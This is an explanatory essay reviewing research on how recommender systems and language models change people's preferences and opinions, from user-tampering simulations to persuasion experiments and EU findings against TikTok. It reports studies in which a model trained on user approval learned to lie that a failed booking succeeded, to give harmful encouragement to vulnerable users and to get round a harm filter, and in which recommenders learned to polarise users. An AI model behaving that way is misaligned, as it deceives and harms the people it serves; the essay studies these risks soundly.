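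The gain of 53% depends heavily on how the model defines enthusiasm. Each enthusiast values a niche item at 99 if 1% of users are enthusiasts, and at 999 if 0.1% are. Finding them therefore adds about 1 to the average benefit per visit, however few they are. That average is 1.86 under the popular-only policy, and 1/1.86 is about 54%. Almost all of the gain goes to the enthusiasts. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with less extreme tastes and a platform that did not know how tastes were distributed. Exploring again reduced engagement only slightly and could greatly increase the benefit. These simulations are better evidence for the general point than the 53% figure.

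### When recommendations change what people want

So far, each person's tastes have stayed fixed. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show how much can depend on this. Their recommender never shows anything harmful. Users either pick one of its suggestions or go and find something themselves, and only in the second case can they come across harmful material. The probability of harm per visit is

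P(harm) = (1 − P(accepts a suggestion)) × h

where h is the harmful material's share of the total appeal of everything the person could choose.

If preferences are fixed, so is h. The platform can then reduce harm only by making its suggestions more attractive, so showing the highest-scoring items both maximises clicks and minimises harm. If h is 5% and people accept 80% of suggestions, the probability of harm is 1%. Raising acceptance to 90% halves it. A more accurate ranking model is therefore safer in this setting. Adding a penalty for harm to the objective does not change which items score highest, however large the penalty.

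Chee and colleagues then let each choice shift the person's tastes towards the chosen item. Harmless videos about dieting, for instance, might make extreme diets more appealing. If the more attractive suggestions raise acceptance to 90% but also raise h from 5% to 12%, the probability of harm rises from 1% to 1.2%. A company that treated its users' tastes as fixed could add a harm penalty, see that it made no difference to the best ranking, and wrongly conclude that the ranking was already as safe as possible.

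The researchers used simulated users, built from real film ratings, to test methods that account for changing tastes. They labelled harmful films using parental guidance on the film site IMDb. Their methods did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. The model is unlike any real feed because the researchers assumed perfect filtering, whereas real recommenders show some harmful posts. They assumed this to isolate the harm that a recommender can cause without ever showing anything harmful.

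### What planning adds

The recommender with the top-ranked items changes people's tastes as a side effect, but a system that plans may have an incentive to change them. Suppose a feed can show a person either a cookery video, which they will click with probability 0.5, or the first part of a serial, which they will click with probability 0.2. The serial also gives them a taste for serials, so from the next visit on they click with probability 0.7. A ranker that predicts only the next click shows the cookery video every time. It has no incentive to create the taste for serials, because its calculation leaves out later clicks.

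Reinforcement learning can maximise a longer total,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next visit, and so on, and γ is the discount factor. Showing the serial costs 0.3 clicks now and gains 0.2 at every later visit. If the visits continue indefinitely, it pays off whenever γ is above 0.6. The system needs no concept of a taste or a person to discover this. It only has to find, by trial and error, that more clicks follow when it shows the serial first.

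The person in this example may be delighted to have found the serial, but the calculation would be the same if the new taste were for political abuse. Planning adds an incentive to change people in whatever way raises the total, and whether they would approve makes no difference unless the objective includes it.

### Incentives that selection can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training only short-sighted systems can fail as a safeguard. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as its users. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent.

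In their simplest test with rewards, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current reward should never cooperate, and in ordinary training such learners almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop of selection, called population-based training. Many learners ran side by side, and at intervals the program replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to be cooperating were collecting the extra points, so they scored well and were copied. With large populations, cooperation became common, although each learner was still trained only on the current reward.

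Q-learning, a standard algorithm, also mostly cooperated in three of five runs with no outer loop to select for it, even with the discount factor γ set to zero. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it often cooperated just as it received the reward for having cooperated before, and it wrongly attributed that reward to the current action.

The same researchers built a toy news recommender in which showing a topic prominently made users more interested in it, and users who saw little of interest came back less often. They trained 20 small neural networks to predict clicks, applying selection among them every 10 steps. Selection made the predictions improve sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of users who remained.

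This experiment comes close to testing whether a stronger model changes its users more. The recommenders trained with selection changed users less than the ordinary ones did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. But the changes in users may also cause the higher accuracy, since a system that makes its users more predictable will become more accurate.

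They also tried repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had made. This remedy largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a learner that explicitly plans ahead. They trace two routes by which a recommendation can affect later rewards. In the intended route, the system shows something the person already likes and the person clicks. In the other, the recommendation changes the person's opinions, which leads to more clicks later. User tampering is "learnable" if a system can gain by the second route. A system "exploits" it if, in at least some situations, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its choices had no effect on opinions. A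 system that influences people's opinions therefore exploits user tampering only if that influence explains what it recommends.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises partisan users' chance of clicking their own side's articles, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, though they simplified it heavily.

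The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested a left-wing user with left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, and in the second half it switched to left-wing ones. Polarising the user could raise the average number of clicks on 15 left-wing articles from six, at the starting rate of 40%, to about 11, at the maximum rate. With right-wing users the system did the reverse, and with centrists, whom it could not polarise, it just showed centrist articles. It followed the same strategy with partisan users who were not part of its training.

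A much cruder policy performed about as well. It recommended the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the system learned to tamper every time they retrained it, even though a less manipulative policy would have performed almost as well. The result also means that planning helped little, at least in this simulation. The comparison is imperfect, because the cruder policy's random phase includes some articles from the opposing side and so polarises users a little by chance.

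The experiment shows that a planner can find and use such an effect if it exists, but it can't show that real opinions respond this way, because the researchers wrote the response into the program. They also used a simple version of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. The deep-learning versions suited to a large platform have no such guarantee, so they might not find the strategy.

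### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before releasing a new recommender, companies predict how it would change users' preferences. The company trains a neural network on past records of what people saw and chose, to estimate how their preferences changed over time. It then runs the proposed recommender on this model of its users and compares the predicted preferences with some standard of acceptable change.

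That standard is the hardest part, because people's tastes change all the time, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues use two rough benchmarks: the person's original preferences, and how those preferences would have changed with random recommendations, which the paper calls "natural" shifts. They score each item the person later chooses against both benchmarks, so a recommender does badly if it satisfies only the tastes it has created.

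They tested this on simulated users whose preferences could drift towards either of two regions. In both regions, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement. The table gives average totals over a run.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
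| Planning, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted system, largely by steering users into one region. Judged by their original preferences, users got no value from what they ended up choosing. The short-sighted system pushed them in the same direction, though less strongly, even though it had no incentive to. The penalised planner kept users much closer to both benchmarks, but got 8% less engagement than the short-sighted system and 30% less than the unrestricted planner. A company that already had the extra engagement might find it hard to give up.

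In practice, a company would have to train and judge its recommender with an imperfect model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues did both with their learned model, they estimated the unrestricted planner's combined score at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The estimates still correctly placed the penalised planner far ahead. Being able to predict how people will change is therefore useful for avoiding manipulation as well as for carrying it out.

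The researchers chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive, and they say not every real setting will be like this. The benchmarks are also debatable. If a recommendation leads someone to take up chess, the penalty would count against the system because the person's preferences have moved away from their original ones. A feed of random videos, meanwhile, is hardly a natural influence.

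None of these simulations includes people who make content. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, note that most simulators used to train such recommenders treat the available content as fixed. This seems to leave out a good deal, since publishers and political parties said they had changed what they posted on Facebook to suit its ranking formula.

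### Russell's claim about predictable users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Carroll's co-authors, argues in *Human Compatible* that manipulation of this kind is already happening. He writes that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In the same passage, quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he says that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent". On Russell's account, then, the harm requires an enormous audience and the wrong objective, but not much capability.

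The first step of the argument holds only if the user predictably clicks on something the platform can supply. If a user is equally likely to want football or cookery on a given evening, a feed that shows one of them will get a click half the time. If the user comes to want football nine evenings out of ten, the same feed can get a click 90% of the time by showing football. A user who reliably ignores everything is also predictable, but the platform gets no clicks from them.

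The second step is that the algorithm learns to bring this about. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do so but doubts that current ones do. It argues that any gain from making people more predictable would probably be tiny compared with random variation and with the gain from serving people's existing preferences. The post also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them what exists. Someone who discovers a new channel and then watches all its videos has become more predictable, but their underlying tastes may not have changed.

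A further objection is that most deployed rankers are short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues themselves describe recommenders as traditionally myopic, and the publicly documented systems largely fit that description. X's ranker scores each post separately by the actions it is likely to get. Such a system cannot learn that showing a post that gets few clicks today will lead to more clicks next month.

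This objection challenges Russell's account of why recommenders change their users more than the claim that they do. The short-sighted recommender in Carroll's simulation changed its users too, and on X, turning on the algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists and shifted some of their political opinions. Those effects don't show that the system chose posts because they would change people. By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, that would require evidence that the system would have chosen differently if the posts had no such effect, and nobody has published a test of this on a real platform. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for the first three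 of these ideas as mixed. Russell's claim is best read as a warning about what the incentive could lead to, since the political consequences he lists go far beyond the evidence.

### Reinforcement learning in live recommenders

Several companies have trained recommenders for longer-term results. Carroll and colleagues called this a growing trend in 2022 and credited work at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere with significant real-world gains. The risk of manipulation depends on how far ahead such a system optimises and what it controls.

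*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Minmin Chen et al., 2019) describes YouTube's best-known reinforcement-learning recommender. The system retrieved candidates from a pool of millions of videos. In training, it credited each recommendation with the engagement that followed over the next several hours, not only the immediate response. That window is long enough for the system to learn that one video tends to lead to an evening's viewing, but far too short for it to learn how changing someone's politics over a month would affect their engagement.

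*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Qingpeng Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that Kuaishou launched in its main app for a longer-term goal, shortening the time before people came back. The learner adjusted the weights that combined other models' predictions into a score, rather than picking videos itself, so it had fairly coarse control over what anyone saw. It might learn that a certain kind of user returns sooner when the score gives more weight to comments, but it would struggle to carry out a plan like the three-phase one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

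Facebook has experimented with deep reinforcement learning outside the feed, for notifications. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post cited this work and said the choice of method suggests at least some short-term planning, but could not tell from Facebook's paper whether a short-sighted method would have worked as well.

Newer systems use reinforcement learning more widely, but not necessarily to plan. Kuaishou's OneRec learns from a reward model's score for one video at a time, so it has no more incentive to change users than an ordinary ranking model has. Meta's newer system for ranking Reels in sequences probably optimises over no more than one session. Among these feed systems, Kuaishou's retention learner, which predates the other two, had the clearest incentive to influence what people do on later days.

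### Selection by A/B test

A company can favour long-run effects without building a planner. Carvalho (2022) observes in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* that operators select recommenders to improve a metric, whether through human choices or reinforcement learning. Suppose two versions of a feed get the same engagement on the first day, but one shows slightly more serials, and after a month 2% more of its users habitually check for new episodes. A one-day test would find no difference, while a one-month test of return visits would favour the version with more serials. If the company releases the winner and repeats the test with new variants, its feed may become steadily better at forming habits, even though every version of the ranking model predicts only the next action and no engineer set out to change users.

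This is much like the outer loop in Krueger's experiments, except that engineers do the selecting. It is slower, because a retention test takes weeks, while Krueger's program could select every few steps. The effect also has to appear before the test ends and be large enough to distinguish from chance. However, big platforms can detect very small effects, such as Meta's 0.15% rise in Instagram sessions.

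Selecting for return visits doesn't have to work against users, since people also come back to a feed they have found useful. A long enough test can also expose a harmful change, as when Facebook found that extra notifications lowered engagement over a year. But a return visit counts the same whether it comes from a habit someone is glad to have or one they would like to break.

Carvalho's own simulation contains a starker case, in which engagement depends on users being dissatisfied. Users either cooperate with their neighbours in a network or cheat them, and they ask for a new neighbour only when the current one cheats. Engagement is measured by the number of requests acted on. A recommender that always suggests cheats gets the most engagement, and one that always suggests cooperators gets the least, because satisfied users stop asking. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement generally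 left users worse off overall than those trained to increase cooperation, but Carvalho found exceptions.

The equivalent of Krueger's remedy here would be for a company to move users to a different version every day. Each version would then be tested on people whom the others had changed, so no version's lasting effects would count in its favour. But the company would also miss lasting effects that users welcomed. It would learn more by keeping each person on one version and asking them, at the start and end of the test, what they want from the feed and whether they are happy with how much they use it. The company could then reject a version that brought people back more often but left more of them unhappy with how much they used the feed.

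## From choosing messages to writing them: persuasion by language models

Unlike a recommender, a language model can write something new for a particular reader. To win support for road pricing, for example, it could prompt the reader for an objection to the scheme, answer it, and try another argument if the first one fails.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared displaying a product prominently with arguing for it. In the study, 2,012 frequent e-book readers picked a book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, but didn't tell most participants. Some people used a search page that moved sponsored books towards the top. Others talked to a chatbot, which in some versions was instructed to steer them towards those books.

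| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

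Chance alone would give 20%. The second and third rows used the same interface, so the increase from 26.8% to 61.2% comes from what the chatbot wrote. The test puts recommenders at a disadvantage in one respect, because the promoted books were chosen at random, whereas a real recommender would promote books it expected the person to like. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

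Salvi and colleagues also ran an approximate test of whether people endorsed the influence. They let everyone swap the book for a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. Most people who kept their book the first time kept it again, but the share keeping it fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom the chatbot had tried to persuade and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page.

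The five models behind the chatbot did not differ significantly, but all were among the strongest available, so the result is little evidence about weaker ones. In politics the choice of model may matter more. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that earlier research found Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

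### Size, training and instructions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) separately measured the effects of several things that might make a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

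Across all the models, the fitted relation between size and persuasion was

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of computation used to train the smaller and the larger model. Ten times the computation therefore adds about 1.6 points, and a hundred times adds 3.2. The slope was similar, at 1.83, among open models to which the researchers had given identical conversational training. Among commercial models, which had gone through different training at different companies, it was 0.32 and could easily have been zero.

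To train for persuasion directly, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. This is much like ranking a feed, except that the candidates are new each time and the target is a changed opinion instead of a click.

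| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation | +1.59 | Higher, if other training is the same |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training to imitate successful conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model, commercial models | +0.63 | Not given |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | Lower, by 16 for one GPT-4o version |
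| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | Not given |

The instruction to use facts increased persuasion as much as multiplying the training computation by more than 25 would, according to the fitted line. The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were probably the same size, but their persuasiveness differed by more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of an open model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

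So what developers train and tell a model to do can matter more than its size. But persuasion also depends on capability. The reward model helped because it could predict which reply would persuade, which is itself a narrow capability. It also needed varied replies to choose from, and the researchers suspect that it helped commercial models less because their candidate replies were too similar.

Much of the persuasion came from checkable claims, and each additional one was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when instructed to argue from information. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

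False claims didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making as many claims as possible, and rewarding only persuasion does nothing to prevent it.

### Champion debaters and real petitions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI models shifted it by a further 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

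The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when its replies were held to roughly the length and speed of theirs. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the volume of information, not from special insight into the person. Posts in a feed are usually short, so the restricted version may be the better guide to what a language model could do there.

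People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Campaigns want to change what people do as well as their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But arguing from information about the issue, the best approach for changing opinions, produced the smallest rise in signing of eight strategies (16.2 points), while a mixture of all of them produced the largest (23.7).

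Opinions also moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A model trained on recorded actions, as recommender systems are trained on clicks and shares, might therefore mobilise sympathisers but convert hardly anyone, and a study that measured only opinions would miss the mobilisation.

### Training on users' approval

Recommenders learn from what their users do, and a chatbot company can similarly train its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback could lead a model to manipulate and deceive users. Two of them had earlier studied preference shifts in recommender systems.

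The researchers started with a small version of Llama, Meta's open language model, that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained the model on the ratings, collected new ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users approved. In another setting, where a booking tool always failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

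In a more realistic version, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background details and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model.

The small average effect of personalisation in the persuasion experiments doesn't rule out a large effect on a few people. A tactic that moves 2% of people by 20 points and has no effect on anyone else raises the average by 0.4 points, about what personalisation added in those experiments. This arithmetic doesn't show that the participants included such a group.

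The usual safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by casting doubt on the trip.

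To behave this way, the model needed to be able to tell users apart, and its training target had to reward treating some of them badly. It did not need long-range planning. Training covered one or two exchanges at a time, and attempts to optimise over as many as ten were too unstable to increase the harm significantly.

The conditions were highly artificial, however. All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided which of them would reward bad advice. The background details generally hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result did not rely on those hints. In a setting where the model advised users on risky choices, users who made the harmful choice had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. The experiments show that a model trained this way can find vulnerable users if they exist and reward harmful behaviour, but not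 how many real users are like this.

### Tuning posts to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to please an audience instead of the person they were talking to. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each wrote two versions of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, said which version they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions and, in the method shown here, also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

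| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report an "engagement boost" of 7.5%, which is the 57.5% in the fifth row minus the 50% that would be a tie. Along with this boost, posts containing false information nearly tripled, even though the model was instructed to stay truthful. Some of the errors were small, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

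In the last row, Llama also became more popular with readers, but its posts became more accurate. In sales, Qwen made more false claims but barely won more often, so this can hardly have been a trade of accuracy for success. El and Zou's headline figures obscure some of this because they pair results from different training runs. For instance, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation reported beside it is Qwen's.

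The experiments also don't show whether a stronger model would do more harm, since both models had about 8 billion parameters. Real people judged only the sales pitches, and preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. Nobody tested whether they would also prefer the less accurate posts.

### Generated feeds and advertisements

Platforms have begun to fill feeds with generated material, but they still mostly choose from what people post. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a feed made up entirely of AI-generated videos, which people create with Meta's tools or by remixing other people's videos. The recommender selects among these public posts, as it does with Reels. Meta said the feed would become more personalised over time, but that is still some way from making a video for one viewer and revising it based on their reaction.

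Vibes also started small. It had about 2 million daily users in early November 2025 and was growing by 1% a week, according to Briefly's *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed*, which summarises a Business Insider report. By comparison, billions of people use Meta's other apps. Social Media Today reported that Meta has since tested a separate Vibes app, starting in Brazil and Mexico.

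Advertising comes closer to a closed loop. A language model can write several versions of an ad, the ranking models that learn from GEM can select which version each person sees, and the resulting clicks can guide the next round of writing. Meta has built parts of this loop. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Meta employees describe training a reward model, using it to train an ad-writing model called AdLlama, and running an A/B test.

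Meta said in late 2025 that its tools for generating video ads had reached an annual revenue rate of $10 billion, and that this was growing nearly three times as fast as overall advertising revenue. The figure indicates how widely the tools are used, but not how much generated video adds to sales, because advertisers might have bought other ads instead.

Meta's published measures for these products are clicks, conversions, revenue and numbers of users, which don't show whether generated ads or videos change what people believe, or how often people regret a purchase. Salvi and colleagues' offer of a dollar for the book gives a rough measure of regret, but they tested a chatbot in an experiment, not a feed.

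### Persuasion outside paid experiments

Nearly all the large effects come from studies that paid people for their attention. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion on people who had other things to do. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them got a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. At the end, some of the others had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

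The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to changes in support of about 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion and 21 from the open conversation.

The difference arose mainly because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Weak models don't explain the difference, because in a separate test, open conversations with the two models behind the chatbot moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

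Those who did encounter it were not moved much either. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on each was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is simply a weaker message: the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a conversation, against 212 in the open one. Users noticed something as well. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, though their actual use did not measurably fall.

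A feed chooses the subject, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to mention the economy. But the reader can swipe past a post in a second, and most posts aren't conversations. When Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues gave people a 200-word message to read, opinion shifted by about 7 points, compared with 10 or more in conversation, and even those readers were paid participants. So neither Velez's tiny effect nor the large ones can simply be assumed to apply to generated posts.

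The effects also fade. After a month, about two-fifths of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the contest with debaters and other human persuaders five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Repetition might sustain an effect, but Velez and colleagues saw no clear build-up in their weekly surveys.

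Participants in these experiments usually heard only one side. In an election, both parties can use language models, and if the models are equally persuasive, their effects may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the models, since they decide which positions the models will argue for.

They add that the number of people who see a message generally varies far more than its persuasiveness. A message that persuades one reader in ten changes 10,000 minds if 100,000 people see it. One that persuades only one reader in a thousand changes 100,000 minds if a feed shows it to 100 million.

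## TikTok's feed and the rulings on addictive design

TikTok's main feed, "For You", plays short videos one at a time. At 20 seconds a video, an hour of use gives the system 180 records of what a person finished, replayed or skipped, compared with one or two from an hour of television. TikTok also mostly avoids having to guess which post held the person's attention, as companies must when their apps show several at once. TikTok relies little on the accounts someone follows, so it can personalise the feed before a new user has followed anybody.

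Narayanan argued in *TikTok's Secret Sauce* (2022) that TikTok's recommender was fairly standard and that the app's design explained much of its success. If so, some of the recommender's apparent capability comes from the full-screen format, which gives an ordinary model better data.

### Updating a model within minutes

Companies have traditionally retrained recommenders on batches of records, perhaps once a day. Zhuoran Liu and colleagues at ByteDance described a faster method in *Monolith* (2022). Their system pairs each user action with the model's inputs at the time of the recommendation, and trains a copy of the model on the pair almost immediately. Every few minutes, it updates the copy that serves users. The model's lookup tables are too large to send whole, so the system sends only the rows that have changed.

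Monolith also gives each user and item its own row. Many recommenders make IDs share rows to save memory, which mixes up what the model learns about unrelated videos. Monolith instead drops IDs that are rare or have not appeared recently.

In tests on advertising data, accuracy rose slightly as the updates became more frequent. But the paper describes a product that ByteDance sold to other companies, so it is better evidence of the firm's methods in 2022 than of how TikTok's feed works now.

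A feed can adapt to one person without retraining if its model takes that person's last few views as an input, because its predictions then change after every swipe. Frequent retraining helps more with new videos and sudden trends.

### How fast the feed adapts

The best-known audit is the Wall Street Journal's *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* (2021). Reporters ran more than 100 automated accounts and gave each a set of interests, which it expressed only by lingering on some videos and skipping others. TikTok identified most of the interests in under two hours, and some in under 40 minutes. After 36 minutes, 93% of the videos shown to one account that lingered on sad videos were about sadness or depression.

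TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than automated accounts. That is a fair reason not to treat 93% as typical, though a person having a bad week may behave rather like the automated account. The test is also little evidence of how capable the model is, since a crude rule that shows more of whatever someone watched longest could produce a similar result.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), Boeker and Urman used automated accounts to compare how much different user actions influenced later recommendations. TikTok doesn't need people to follow anyone in order to recommend videos, but following an account had the most influence, then liking a video, then watching a larger part of one.

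Real users' feeds are more mixed. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere et al., 2024) analysed viewing histories that volunteers had donated, and estimated that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos reflected interests the person had already shown. The rest could be exploration, popular videos, or matches the method missed.

### The European Commission's findings

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create in the European Union and to take effective measures against them. The European Commission enforces these duties, and in 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok. The July set concerned protections for minors, and the other two concerned the feed and the features around it.

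In its preliminary findings in February, the European Commission blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a "highly personalised recommender system" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The first three are parts of the deployment, but the fourth could refer to the model's accuracy, its objective or both. The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and wanted TikTok to introduce effective breaks, phase out infinite scroll and adapt the recommender.

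TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

In November the Commission addressed the recommendations themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more and more of a subject when a user shows interest in it. This can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

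Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials built the case by obtaining internal documents and examining some 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and the design of such systems. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because their concern was repetition. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". They have kept their test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

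The November findings are mainly about the algorithm's objective. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of people's choice to see less of something. Suppose a predicted long view adds three points to a dieting video's score, and a tap on "not interested" in such videos subtracts two. The video still gains a point. A more accurate model would not solve this, because the person may well watch the video to the end.

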